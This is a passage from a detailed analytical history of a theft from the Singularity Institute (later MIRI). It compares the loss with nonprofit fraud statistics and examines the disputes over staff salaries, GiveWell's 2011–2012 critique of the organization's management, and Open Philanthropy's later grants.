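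The *Washington Post* later examined filings from 2008 to 2012 and found more than 1,000 nonprofits that had reported a diversion, the ten largest of which may have totaled more than half a billion dollars, according to an extract in Hot Air's *Inside the hidden world of thefts and scams at America's nonprofits* (2013). About half of the organizations did not state their total loss (ThinkAdvisor, 2013). PBS's *Post Report Finds Fraud, Embezzlement at Non-Profits* described them all as losses of a quarter of a million dollars or more. This misreads the threshold, because the 5% tests also cover much smaller losses, such as the institute's.

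KQED's *Local Nonprofits on List of Organizations Hit by Theft, Fraud* counted nearly 50 organizations in the San Francisco Bay Area and noted that a few diversions in the database were legal transactions rather than thefts. KQED removed one charity from its list because the charity had reported some stolen checks but said it had lost no money.

A thousand cases in five years is not many for a sector as large as the American one. Nonprofit Quarterly, a trade magazine, pointed to eleven cases in Connecticut and three in Alabama and called the list a testament to the sector's honesty. But the count would also be low if most charities hid their losses. Gary Snyder (2012), a specialist in charity fraud, took that view of the IRS review and called its results a small percentage of a much larger problem.

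Small charities are almost certainly underrepresented. In 2009, a charity with receipts under $500,000 and modest assets could file the 990-EZ and so skip the question. If the institute's receipts had been about $132,000 lower, it could legally have done the same, and its theft would have been missing from both counts. Both counts also leave out undiscovered thefts.

A study cited by the *Post* attributed one-sixth of all major embezzlements to nonprofits and religious organizations, second only to financial services, according to Venable's *A Primer on Detecting, Preventing, and Investigating Nonprofit Fraud* (2015). That share of known cases does not show what fraction of charities suffer a theft in a given year, and nobody seems to know. As recently as May 2026, Fortune wrote that there is no clear data on how common nonprofit fraud is. Muehlhauser was very likely right that thefts from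 charities are more common than they appear, but he had no way to know how much more common.

### An ordinary sum at a very small charity

The best evidence on the size of losses comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. For its report *Occupational Fraud 2026*, examiners around the world each described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in which someone had defrauded their own organization. The median loss across the 2,402 usable cases was $104,000.

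Nonprofits made up a tenth of the cases and had the lowest median loss, $69,000. The institute lost 1.7 times that. Prices have risen by about half since 2009, so its loss was closer to $180,000 in current money, more than two and a half times the nonprofit median. It was still well within the normal range, since a quarter of all the cases involved at least $600,000. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $125,000 when two people acted together, which is close to what the institute lost to the two people it won judgments against.

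These medians probably overstate the typical theft. Each examiner reported only their largest case, and most examiners worked in-house for one employer. A charity with four salaried employees does not have a fraud examiner on staff and may not hire one over a missing $5,000. The survey also covers only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible.

Organizations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss of any size group, $126,000, and so lost a far larger share of their income than larger organizations did. Tampering with checks and other payments was also more than twice as common among them. The group includes businesses many times the size of the institute, so even this comparison understates how unusual the institute's loss was relative to its income.

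The survey has no figures for losses as a share of each victim's budget, which is the measure the critics had in mind. The closest figure is the examiners' estimate that organizations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. The institute lost nearly four times that share to a single theft. But the 5% is an educated guess, and it includes undiscovered fraud.

Theft has brought other small organizations just as close to ruin. *Nonprofit groups often seek restitution, not prosecution, when money goes missing* (Stephens and Flaherty, 2013), a follow-up to the *Post* investigation, described the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that lost about $100,000 to a senior manager. A colleague learned of it in 2010 when the bank called to say the account was empty. The think tank was separating from a sister organization that had shared its accounting, and its own systems were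 not yet running. The Mill Creek Athletic Association, which runs youth sports leagues near Atlanta, lost $128,000 to a former treasurer, and its president said that "we were about to sink."

Losses on this scale do happen to small nonprofits, but that hardly answers the critics, who said a competent organization would have prevented the theft. The think tank's example tends to support them, since it lost the money when nobody was paying attention to the accounts.

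The institute found its theft in a less typical way. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE survey, nearly three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. A very small office has few colleagues who might notice and report a theft, so it depends more on someone reading the accounts. Frauds found by reconciling the accounts had lasted a median of eight months, compared with twelve for those exposed by a tip.

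### Police, settlements and repeat offenders

The institute pursued its case further than most victims do. The table compares the outcomes the IRS found for the diversions reported in 2009 with those in the ACFE survey, which covers all kinds of organizations.

| | IRS, diversions reported for 2009 | ACFE, cases from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 285 | 2,402 |
| Legal action | 29% led to civil or criminal charges | Victims referred 54% to law enforcement and sued in 25% |
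| Punishment | 16% led to jail or probation | 72% of referrals led to a conviction |
| Full recovery of the money | 3% | 15% |
| Partial recovery | 4% | 29% |

The IRS percentages are probably too low. Its staff worked from tax filings and public information, so they would have missed a repayment that nobody mentioned. They also counted early, since ThinkAdvisor (2012) reported the results in April 2012, when the institute had either just won its judgments or was still waiting for them. The examiners in the ACFE survey had investigated their cases themselves and were more likely to know the outcomes. Even so, 56% of the victims in that survey recovered nothing, so the institute's small recovery was poor but not unusual.

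Among organizations that did not go to the police, 35% gave fear of publicity as a reason, which is about one in six of all cases. Half considered their own discipline sufficient, and a fifth had reached a private settlement. Referrals to the police fell from 69% of cases in the 2008 edition of the survey to 54% in 2026.

The Progressive Policy Institute promised not to take legal action as long as the manager kept repaying the money, and it told neither the police nor its donors. The Spa Creek Conservancy in Annapolis also demanded repayment privately. Its president told Stephens and Flaherty, "We thought we had successfully brushed that under the rug." Neither organization's leader had known that the accountants had disclosed the loss on the tax return. These cases support Muehlhauser's claim about concealment better than any percentage does, although they became public only because the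 concealment failed.

Nonprofit Quarterly looked through the *Post*'s database and got the opposite impression, that most of the victims seem to take legal action. Both views could be true if charities that admit a loss on a public form are also more willing to call the police. In that case, the database would overstate how often charities in general report thefts.

The board member's claim about serial embezzlers has less support. In the ACFE survey, 88% of perpetrators had never been charged with fraud, as far as the examiners knew, and only 4% had a prior conviction. About 6% had been disciplined or fired for fraud by a previous employer. This suggests that most embezzlers are first offenders, or at least have never been caught before.

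An embezzler whose past victims all settled quietly would also have a clean record. People who deal with these cases worry about repeat offenders. The attorney general of the District of Columbia urged charities to report thefts to prevent "serial embezzlements," and the president of the Mill Creek association said that officials there had feared the treasurer might "hit" another nonprofit. Preventing further thefts is a reasonable ground for prosecution even if only a few thieves repeat the crime. But the evidence falls well short of showing that embezzlers typically steal from many charities.

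### Whether donors punish honesty

The institute's income shows no sign that donors punished it for disclosing the theft. Contributions rose in 2010, the first full year after Vassar's email, dipped in 2011, and rose above their 2010 level in 2012. This is weak evidence, because a few large donors gave much of the money and donations might have grown faster without the theft.

The complaints on record, including Karnofsky's, were mostly that the institute had explained too little. One reader reported that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without an outside audit. Neither Karnofsky nor the student said the institute should have kept quiet about the theft. A fuller explanation might have satisfied Karnofsky, and an audit might have satisfied the student.

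Another reader compared charities to companies that hide computer break-ins. Each one that stays silent makes the honest ones look worse, which gives the next victim more reason to stay silent. Donors can weaken this incentive by giving credit for disclosure, but ignoring the theft itself would be a mistake. Suppose one charity in ten has discovered a theft, and nine out of ten of those hide it. Out of 100 charities, one discloses a theft and nine of the other 99 are hiding one. A charity that has reported nothing therefore has only a 9% chance of having discovered a theft, while the one that disclosed has certainly had one.

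Donors, however, are mainly concerned about future thefts. A charity that has caught a thief and changed how it handles money may well be safer than one where nobody has ever checked the books against the bank statements.

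## The dispute over salaries and spending

After Reinhart posted his first draft on April 25, 2011, much of the discussion was about Yudkowsky's salary, and one reader was surprised that nobody had mentioned the theft. Reinhart had written that the institute paid Yudkowsky $95,550 in 2009 and a further $83,934 for finishing the Sequences, his long series of essays on rationality. The two payments totaled $179,484, or 28% of what the institute received that year.

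### One salary listed twice

There was no further payment. Form 990 reports the cost of each main program separately from officers' pay, and the institute's 2009 return listed the Summit, the visiting fellows and Yudkowsky's writing as its three programs. The writing presumably cost little beyond his salary, so most or all of the $83,934 reported for it was salary that the return had already listed under his name. Reinhart took it for a bonus, or perhaps an advance on the book that Yudkowsky was making out of the essays.

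In the comments under *SIAI Fundraising*, Reinhart acknowledged that adding up the program section would have revealed the mistake. That section only sorts spending already included in the main accounts, so its total is not added to them. Anyone who adds program costs to salaries therefore counts some dollars twice.

Before the correction, a past donor called the payment "the worst thing I've ever learned about SIAI." Another reader called $180,000 "ludicrous" and argued that giving the institute a dollar was like giving 28 cents of it to someone who was already very well paid. This assumes that the institute would divide an extra dollar the same way as the rest of its budget. As someone replied, that is surely wrong, though they too thought a salary of $180,000 would be unreasonable.

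Yudkowsky answered that he had received only his standard salary. Reinhart corrected the draft the same day and apologized, and Yudkowsky told him he didn't need to. One reader had never donated, partly because they assumed that an organization with a small staff and a large income must pay its staff highly, and now gave $10, partly as a self-imposed fine for the bias. Around 2013, someone else misread the same return in the same way and guessed that Yudkowsky had probably received a good part of the $83,934 on top of his salary.

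### The extra month

Yudkowsky said that $84,000 sounded right for his 2009 salary, but the return lists $95,550. He explained that Paychex, the institute's payroll company, had mistakenly paid his January 2010 salary in 2009. At $83,934 a year, a month's pay is $6,995, which seems to account for only three-fifths of the $11,616 difference between that salary and the amount on the return.

The problem is probably the $84,000 figure rather than the explanation. That figure was the cost of a program, and the institute may have charged some of his time to something else, such as management. His pay in the 2008 return, $88,610, is a better starting point.

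| Assumed yearly salary | One month's pay | Thirteen months' pay | Compared with the $95,550 on the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83,934 (cost of the writing program, 2009) | $6,995 | $90,929 | $4,621 too low |
| $88,610 (Yudkowsky's pay, 2008) | $7,384 | $95,994 | $444 too high |

The 2008 salary plus the extra month's pay comes within half a percent of the 2009 figure. Someone who joined the institute after the error also remembered discussing it with Willey, so the error very likely happened as Yudkowsky described.

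In his draft, Reinhart calculated that Yudkowsky's salary rose by 20% in 2008 and 7.8% in 2009, while Yudkowsky said it was roughly constant from 2008 to 2010. The second raise was almost certainly just the early January payment, since an extra month adds 8.3% to a year's pay. Reinhart left that raise out of *SIAI An Examination*.

The 20% raise does not contradict Yudkowsky, because it came at the start of the period he was describing. It implies that he earned about $74,000 in 2007, so Reinhart's original guess of $70,000 would have been close for that year. A donor could still have asked why the institute raised his pay by nearly $15,000 in 2008, the year it ran a deficit.

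Reinhart predicted that the 2010 return would show only eleven months of Yudkowsky's salary, or about $81,000. In February 2011 the staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky earned $80,000, which could be the eleven-month figure, rounded. They also said that Vassar earned $60,000 and Willey $50,000. But ProPublica gives total officers' pay for 2010 as $201,200. If the staff's figures for Vassar and Willey are right, and the officers were those two and Yudkowsky, about $91,000 is left for Yudkowsky, which looks more like a full year's salary. The staff were giving rough numbers, though, and an error of $10,000 would reverse the result. The full return, which MIRI has posted, lists each officer's pay separately.

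### Lower pay or fewer officers

Total officers' pay had fallen for several years while the institute expanded its programs, which Reinhart took as a sign of careful management. But much of the latest fall came from turnover. In 2008 the institute paid about $185,000 to three officers (Yudkowsky, Tyler Emerson and Susan Fonseca-Klein). In 2009 it paid Yudkowsky and Vassar a total of $147,633, including the extra month. Reinhart had noted in his draft that his chart did not yet account for how long each officer had served.

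After the decline, officers' pay rose by 46% between 2010 and 2011, to $293,547, according to ProPublica. It was about 31% of spending in both years, so the increase reflected the institute's growth rather than a shift of money from programs to managers. Spending on managers and spending on programs were also hard to separate at such a small charity, since Yudkowsky was an officer whose salary paid for one of its three programs.

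Reinhart also noticed that the returns did not describe how the institute reviewed performance or decided on raises. How it set pay was arguably a better question for donors than whether $88,000 was too much, because Yudkowsky sat on the board, and a board normally makes the final decision on officers' pay. MIRI now lists a compensation policy among its public documents. Its returns show that it paid Yudkowsky $103,120 in 2014 and $599,970 in 2024, when its spending was about twelve times its 2009 level.

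### What a researcher should earn

Reinhart thought it reasonable to compare Yudkowsky with professional software developers, and believed Yudkowsky could earn a fair amount more in industry. A commenter who worked in finance agreed that a hedge fund or bank would easily pay him as much. Others doubted the comparison. One had seen no sign that Yudkowsky was an especially good programmer, and pointed out that the institute was then looking for mathematicians, not coders. Another suggested it would be better to compare him with philosophers, writers, teachers and fundraisers, most of whom earn less.

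Someone proposed an experiment in which the institute would put Yudkowsky on half time and half pay, and he would take an ordinary job for the rest of the week to test the market value of his skills. The proposer worried that people in any organization can build comfortable positions for themselves without producing much. Critics answered that a programming job would measure the wrong thing. One of them argued that if a chief executive worth millions a year offered to replace Yudkowsky at half his salary, the institute could hardly call this great progress on the dangers of AI.

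The critics were right about the experiment. A person's market salary shows roughly what a charity might have to pay to keep them, but not whether it should. But the proposer's worry remains, because the institute had no good way to show donors what his research was worth.

Another commenter suggested that the institute paid each person the lowest sum that kept them effective. Yudkowsky defended his salary on nearly the same grounds. He wrote that he was on the "critical path" of the institute's mission, and that a smaller income would force him to spend time and energy getting by. If his research mattered as much as he believed, saving a few thousand dollars would not justify even a small loss of working time, though donors who were unsure about the research had less reason to accept this argument.

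Only the employee knows what that lowest sum is. Yudkowsky said that he spent about as much as he earned and was not saving for retirement. A pay cut would therefore have forced him to live differently, but it would not necessarily have made his work worse. One supporter of his salary was blunter and said that the institute paid him more than he needed to live on so that he could have some luxuries and financial security and feel good about working there. That is an ordinary reason to pay someone well, and it doesn't require any claim about the minimum.

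Nobody in these discussions compared the institute with charities of its own size. The closest anyone came was to mention *Newsweek*'s list of the fifteen highest-paid charity executives, which is little help in judging a salary of $88,000.

### Vassar's $52,000 and the cost of living

Some readers thought the institute paid too little. Its return for 2009 lists $52,083 for Vassar, and one commenter wrote that this was not much in New York, San Francisco or even North Dakota. Another had heard from programmer friends that anything under $90,000 in San Francisco would feel like subsistence. A third commenter thought Yudkowsky's salary was in line with Vassar's because it supported two people. Someone objected that Vassar was the married one, and that basing pay on marital status is questionable and probably illegal.

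They may have been arguing about part of a year's pay. If Vassar's salary started when he became president in mid-February, $52,083 works out to almost $60,000 a year, which is what the staff told Karnofsky he earned. The payroll error may also have added a month's pay, in which case the yearly rate was closer to $54,000.

A reader estimated that Yudkowsky's salary left him $49,957 to live on after taxes, assuming that a quarter of the $95,550 went to benefits. The reader's own household of two, who considered themselves very frugal, spent about $35,000 a year in a place where rent was half as high, and the difference in rent explained the gap. On this estimate Yudkowsky was living modestly. But Form 990 has a separate column for benefits, so the $95,550 was probably all salary and his take-home pay higher, even without the extra month.

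A critic also objected to the institute's being in the Bay Area, arguing that it mostly produced philosophical essays and could do so somewhere cheaper, since Thiel could afford a plane ticket. In reply, someone cited the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. It had moved from Florida to San Francisco around 2007 to be closer to donors and skilled staff, and within a year or two it was receiving gifts of several million dollars. The person citing it had opposed the move and disliked how the foundation spent the money, which makes the testimony more credible. However, Wikipedia was already famous, and large donors might have found it even if the foundation had stayed in Florida.

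### Whether a fundraiser should take less

The same critic objected on moral grounds that Yudkowsky lived in relative comfort on the institute's funds while asking other people to give up a substantial part of their income to prevent a catastrophe. Yudkowsky had said that very small amounts of money might decide the outcome, and the critic argued that he could have rented a smaller home and left the difference for research. The critic expected him to make some visible sacrifice for what he claimed to believe, but not to live in poverty.

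Several people defended him. According to one, he asked others to work where they were most useful and give money where it would do the most good. Since his own most useful work was at the institute, this person argued, the only sensible way for him to give was to accept a lower salary, as long as the cut didn't hurt the work. Another considered what would happen if he gave back $10,000, which was about 11% of his pay but less than 2% of the institute's 2009 spending.

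These replies answer the practical point better than the moral one. Donors often treat a leader's sacrifice as a sign of sincerity, and a pay cut can help a charity more by building trust than by saving money. If Yudkowsky was already earning less than he could elsewhere, as Reinhart believed, the institute could fairly easily have argued that he was making such a sacrifice.

Donors also disagreed about how much they were entitled to know. When someone wondered what Yudkowsky did with his money, he freely said that he spent it on a large, air-conditioned home and healthy food for himself and his girlfriend. A small donor then asked whether the institute was in effect supporting her. He replied, "My salary is my own, to do with as I wish," and refused further questions of that kind.

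The law makes the same distinction, requiring a charity to disclose what it pays its officers but not what they buy. Still, his defense of the salary invited questions about his spending. Someone's household budget is irrelevant if they earn the market rate, but if the argument is that they could not work as well on less, donors will naturally want to know where the money goes.

### Housing for the visiting fellows

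The visiting fellows program cost about $15,000 a month, roughly twice what the institute spent on Yudkowsky. Karnofsky's notes are inconsistent about who received the $1,500 monthly stipend. In one version every fellow received it, but in the other it went only to Peter de Blanc, Steve Rayhawk and Jasen Murray, who ran the program, and the rest got just room and board. The second version is more detailed and probably right. If so, stipends came to $4,500 a month, and most of the other $10,500 went to housing and food.

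Even a fellow with a stipend received only $18,000 a year in cash, less than a quarter of Yudkowsky's salary. Reinhart suggested weighing the cost of more permanent researchers against programs like this one. One salary like Yudkowsky's would have paid for nearly six months of the program, but the two are hard to compare because research was only part of the program. The fellows worked on decision theory and other technical questions, but the staff described the program mostly as a way to spend a few months with interesting people.

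The staff said the program had almost paid for itself in donations. If true, that would make the housing bill much easier to defend, but they gave no figures, and some of those donors might have given anyway. The program in that form was due to end in March 2011, with a "Rationality Bootcamp" to follow from June to mid-August. The notes don't include a reason for the change, so there is no sign that the institute thought the fellows were poor value.

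### Projects dropped or in doubt

The staff said that Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky had started to create, was dropped because he decided it was the wrong problem to work on. They mentioned it to explain why the institute had few impressive achievements, and admitted that the institute had often changed course. Abandoning a project for this reason is better than finishing it out of stubbornness, but donors had still paid for whatever work went into it, and the staff did not say how much that was.

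The institute does not seem to have published what it spent on research under Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was its director of research in 2009. At that year's Summit, Goertzel gave a talk on building beneficial AI through virtual pets and robot children. When Karnofsky asked in February 2011 for everything the institute was doing, the staff did not mention this work. They also said that publishing general advances in AI could be dangerous, which may have made such research awkward for the institute to fund.

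Vassar's main project in early 2011 was to assemble a "Persistent Problems Group" of recognized experts to make sense of confusing research on popular subjects such as nutrition. One LessWrong reader could not see what this had to do with the dangers of AI, and another asked why the group would do better than the many survey articles that scientists already publish. The staff hoped it would demonstrate the institute's competence. They told Karnofsky that it needed funding but might end up outside the institute, so the main expense so far was probably Vassar's time. He earned about $60,000 a year as president.

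## GiveWell's judgment of the institute as an organization

### The interview of February 2011

Karnofsky already doubted that the institute was a good place to give when he met its staff in February 2011. In a June blog post, GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he had written that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. But he did not think a donor could accomplish much good through the institute.

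Most of the answers in Karnofsky's notes came from Jasen Murray, who ran the visiting fellows program. The staff gave rough figures for pay, costs and income. When Karnofsky then asked whether substantially more money would lead to more activity, they said they had no immediate plans for the extra money. They mentioned possible uses, such as Vassar's Persistent Problems Group and better living and working space. A team to build a safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but the staff were still doing the preliminary work.

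Karnofsky took this to mean that the institute was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors. He still wondered whether to tell existing donors to "hold" (keep giving) or "sell" (stop), terms he borrowed from stockbrokers, but he did not choose between them. He said he accepted many of the institute's controversial views but had little sense of whether it had the right team. He wanted to see it do something that many people had tried and few had managed, and suggested patents, publications or marketable inventions. He thought that aiming for such things would also make the staff answerable to something besides their own intuitions. The staff called this a fair view for an outsider and said they were working to prove themselves.

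The staff had mentioned Jaan Tallinn as an impressive supporter, so Karnofsky phoned him in May. In the edited transcript of the call (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn said the institute seemed to "have enough funding for what they're doing now." When Karnofsky admitted that he was struggling to evaluate the team, Tallinn said that he had programmed computers for most of his life and could vouch for their intelligence and their grasp of the problems. That is a real endorsement, but it came from a donor who also said he knew little of the institute's research output, and it has no bearing on whether the team could run an organization.

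### Whether Murray spoke for the institute

That December, a reader commented on *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, Louie Helm's appeal on LessWrong. The reader advised donors to look at Karnofsky's notes from the interview and said it was not a good sign that the institute had no immediate plans for new money. Muehlhauser replied that Murray's answers were "problematic" and did not represent the institute's positions well. He added that the interview was old and that the institute had since published a strategic plan and a video explaining what it would do with donations.

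Louie Helm went much further and said it was a "complete lie" to call this an interview with the institute, because Murray only ran a student summer program and knew nothing about the institute's funding needs. Helm also said that Karnofsky had picked Murray himself because they both came from New York, and that nobody senior had seen the notes before Karnofsky published them.

Karnofsky then explained that he had emailed Vassar to ask whom he should meet, and that Vassar had put him in touch with Murray. A donor and at least one other person had also been in the room. Murray had read the notes afterward and asked Karnofsky to show them to Willey and Vassar. Each had sent corrections, which Karnofsky had made. Helm thanked him and said that he had not known any of this.

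So the institute chose Murray to speak for it, and its president and chief operating officer checked what he had said. If he was the wrong person to ask, that was Vassar's mistake. Muehlhauser had a point that plans had changed by December, since spending rose by 48% in 2011. But the notes are good evidence of what the institute was willing to tell a charity evaluator early that year, and Tallinn's remark about funding is consistent with them.

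The institute still did not clear up the confusion. In January 2012 Karnofsky commented on the GiveWell blog that the institute's representatives had first implied that it had no room for more funding, then implied that it did, and had shown no interest in explaining this to him.

### The critique of May 2012

Four months later Karnofsky published his critique on LessWrong. GiveWell supported the decision not to recommend the institute, but he took sole responsibility for the arguments. He argued that even an AI system designed to be "Friendly" would be extremely dangerous, that the institute overlooked safer software that only gives advice, and that its picture of the future was unlikely. The rest of his case concerned the organization, and he based it entirely on public information.

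He thought a theft so large relative to the budget should not happen at such a small organization, and called it "a major failure of hiring and/or internal controls." He also asked for an official account of what had happened and where the legal case stood, even if some details had to stay private.

Karnofsky had a broader complaint about planning. The strategic plan and the new monthly reports had made the institute more open, he wrote, but he found no "clear metrics or goals by which SI is committing to be measured." Its goals were either very basic, such as a new website, or very vague, such as more papers. He considered this a common weakness of charities. Unlike a company, which soon runs out of customers if it makes something useless, a charity can do useless work for years if its donors like the sound of it.

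He also thought that the institute published little for a staff of its size, and that the staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, which seemed remote from its main goals. They appeared to him to believe, without much evidence, that they were unusually rational, and he worried that this led them to dismiss critics and hire people who already agreed with them. But he liked their sincerity and considered Muehlhauser and Helm a step forward.

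In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a separate thread about this part of the post, Muehlhauser said that he had agreed with most of the points on organization before Karnofsky wrote them. He also admitted feeling uncomfortable suggesting that people donate when he was an intern in the spring of 2011, because he "could see it from the inside and it wasn't pretty." In his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* in July 2012, he wrote that the institute's leaders had often been "pretty irrational about organizational development," and that as far as he knew it lacked impressive endorsements because it had not tried very hard to get them.

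The two men therefore agreed on most of the facts about the institute's management. They disagreed about what a donor should conclude from them.

### From mismanagement to general competence

Karnofsky did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The institute was attempting something new, so donors could not ask whether the same activity had worked elsewhere, as they can with a charity that hands out bed nets. They had to judge the people.

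2. A competent small organization would not lose a fifth of its budget to theft or go for years without measurable goals. Such failures are evidence of low general competence.

3. The institute had no achievements impressive enough to outweigh that evidence.

4. Donors tend to expect too much of an unproven organization, because the organizations they have heard of are mostly the ones that succeeded.

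He concluded that he would be "extremely wary" of investing in the institute even if he fully accepted its mission and knew of no other group pursuing it.

It is hard to dispute that donors had to judge the people, since Muehlhauser himself pointed out that a forecast about the next 30 years does not give quick feedback. The argument depends much more on how far a management failure should lower a donor's opinion.

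Suppose that half of all small charities are competently run, and that 2% of those suffer a large theft, compared with 6% of the rest. A donor who learns that a charity has suffered a large theft should then lower the probability that it is competently run from 50% to 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a theft can be significant evidence of incompetence without proving it, and that one impressive achievement could restore the donor's confidence. They also concern only competence at running a charity, so Karnofsky needed a further step to reach any conclusion about research.

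### Whether management is a separate skill

In July 2012, a LessWrong commenter argued that deciding where to put effort is partly "a cross domain skill," so if the institute had planned its own affairs badly, it would probably choose its research badly too. Yudkowsky answered that finding good mathematical problems is not at all the same skill as managing a nonprofit. He said he had never claimed to be good at managing people, which was why he kept trying to get others to do it, and that donors could judge his research ability from his writings. Someone objected that being a very good art critic doesn't show that a person can paint.

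Yudkowsky was right about the bookkeeping. Many able researchers would make poor treasurers, and universities employ other people to look after the money. The theft is therefore weak evidence about the quality of his mathematics, but it is better evidence against the institute's claim to understand clear thinking in general, because such a general skill should help people choose managers and monitor a bank account.

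Muehlhauser more or less accepted this. When Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's recent improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years, Muehlhauser replied that many of them had cost very little and came straight from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit. He wrote that the institute had lacked "general rationality," not money. Another commenter reported that Yudkowsky had read such a guide in 2000, while founding the institute. If so, the founders had the standard advice but did not manage to apply it.

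Muehlhauser did not accept that success is a good test of rationality, and cited psychological research that found only a weak link between the two. Karnofsky thought the link was strong among people with a good education and no money worries. One reader suggested that the two views could be reconciled, because the tests in such studies mostly measure how well people avoid textbook errors of reasoning and would miss practical mistakes, which had been the institute's worst.

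### Other young charities and new managers

A commenter who had watched several charities develop thought the institute's troubles were quite normal. The commenter wrote that many charities start as informal groups of enthusiasts and take years to become professional organizations, and that the necessary changes look obvious only afterward. The examples were the Wikimedia Foundation, its British counterpart and a music industry association in Western Australia.

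If this is right, the institute's poor management did not set it apart from other young charities as much as Karnofsky supposed. But that hardly makes it a good choice for a donor. A young charity may fail before it can make the change, as the first attempt at a British Wikimedia charity did, and donors can choose one that is already well run, whatever its age. Another reader guessed that the institute was about average among all nonprofits ever started but well below average among those still in existence, and that most groups like it fail because they never find a backer like Peter Thiel. Karnofsky gave a very similar warning about judging by the survivors.

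The change of leadership is a better reply, at least to the criticism about the theft. By May 2012 Vassar was gone and Muehlhauser had been in charge for about six months. Karnofsky said he would not be surprised to see improvement, but preferred to judge the institute by its record while he knew so little about the new managers. That was reasonable then, but would become less so with each year of orderly accounts. Muehlhauser also began at once to meet the demand for a public account of the theft by describing the state of the court case in a comment on the critique.

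One reader gave the institute credit for the appointment, since very few established organizations would put an untrained intern in charge because he seemed right for the job. But new managers could not answer Karnofsky's doubts about the research, because Yudkowsky had been there from the start.

### Withholding money or paying for reform

Karnofsky believed withholding money was likely to do more for the institute's mission than donating. He did not want every donor to stop, and thought the case for giving the institute some funding was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it already had. For people determined to reduce the risk of human extinction, he suggested a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which the donor can recommend grants later. The money would stay committed to the cause, and the institute would have a reason to improve.

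Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to reform the institute than to start a new one. It already had donors, staff and public attention, and it had learned hard lessons about running an organization whose mission sounds to many people like science fiction. He acknowledged that it had a bad reputation among some people, which a new organization would not inherit. He added that reform costs money and does not excite donors.

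He also doubted that donor-advised funds were practical, because the charity that holds the money does not have to follow the donor's wishes. Karnofsky replied that anyone could easily open an account with Vanguard, Schwab or Fidelity, and that none was likely to refuse a grant to the institute. Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed.

Muehlhauser and Karnofsky still disagreed about what to compare the institute with. Muehlhauser compared it with other groups working on the dangers of AI, chiefly the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, while Karnofsky compared it with every charity that asks for donations. Karnofsky also thought that the institute's defense had raised the standard it had to meet. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had answered his criticism of its plans for a safe AI by describing a wider mission of training experts who would do whatever reduced the risk. Karnofsky argued that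 donors can check the results of a narrow mission but have to rely on the quality of the team when the mission is wide, and he was not convinced of the quality of the institute's team.

The institute's history gives some support to both sides. Donors funded it for more than a decade without getting basic bookkeeping, and Muehlhauser said that lack of money was not the obstacle. This favors Karnofsky, because managers have little reason to change if donations arrive anyway. But Yudkowsky explained that he meant funding had kept the institute alive until it found Muehlhauser, and had let it risk paying him before anyone knew he would become director. The institute had a thin reserve, so if every donor had stopped giving, it would soon have had to let go the people who were reforming it.

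Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, asked Karnofsky what kind of organization would be good enough, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if the institute's donors put their money into funds instead. This is a serious problem for the advice, because money in a fund does no good until there is an organization worth giving it to. The advice works better if donors are willing to give the money to the institute itself once it has improved.

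Few donors seem to have followed GiveWell's advice. Two readers gave $3,000 and $1,100 after reading Muehlhauser's reply, and contributions for the whole of 2012 were 51% higher than in 2011, though they might have risen further without the critique. One reader found the critique very persuasive and said they had often heard the opposite advice on LessWrong.

### From critic to funder

Karnofsky kept talking to the institute after it became MIRI. In October 2013 he and two Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, and MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript. Karnofsky began by saying that the three visitors often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, but added, "I don't really know what you guys are doing or why." So two years after the strategic plan, an outsider who had studied the organization closely was still unsure what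 it was doing. MIRI deserves credit for publishing the remark.

By 2016 he was executive director of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had grown out of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000 that August, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). MIRI (2016) described this as its largest grant so far.

Open Philanthropy made the grant despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. Its advisers compared the work they reviewed to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, and Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year. One of its officers, Nick Beckstead, asked MIRI's staff about management practices, staffing and budget. The published reservations include undiplomatic communication and some unprofessional behavior by staff, but nothing about the accounts or the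 theft. Open Philanthropy did not publish what Beckstead learned about management, so the lack of published criticism does not show that he found no problems. However, the assessment was long and frank, and a serious problem with money would probably have come up. By then MIRI had at least $2.4 million in reserve, more than a year's spending.

The grant supports Yudkowsky's claim that management and research are different skills. By 2016 MIRI's management no longer seemed to prevent a large grant, but doubts about its research did. Open Philanthropy also gave the institute credit for writing in depth about how to align AI with human values as early as 2001, long before its finances were in order. Karnofsky had argued only that bad management is evidence of low competence, and this does not refute him. But a donor would have been wrong, by the standards of Karnofsky's own organization, to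 take the theft as proof that the institute had done nothing useful.

Karnofsky's views had also changed, so the grant is not simply a sign that the institute had improved. On September 6, 2016, the day MIRI announced the money, he published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016). He wrote that he had revised his views on the importance of risks from AI, on how much weight to put on metrics and feedback, and on the people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He evidently now gave metrics and feedback less weight, since he had just helped to fund research that his advisers found very hard to evaluate. That undercuts his old complaint about unmeasurable goals, but not his complaint about the theft.

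Open Philanthropy (2017) followed with $3.75 million over three years and explained that it had kept the first grant small because it had doubts about the research. It later added $2,652,500 over two years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019).

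## Changes to management, board and financial controls, 2010 to 2012

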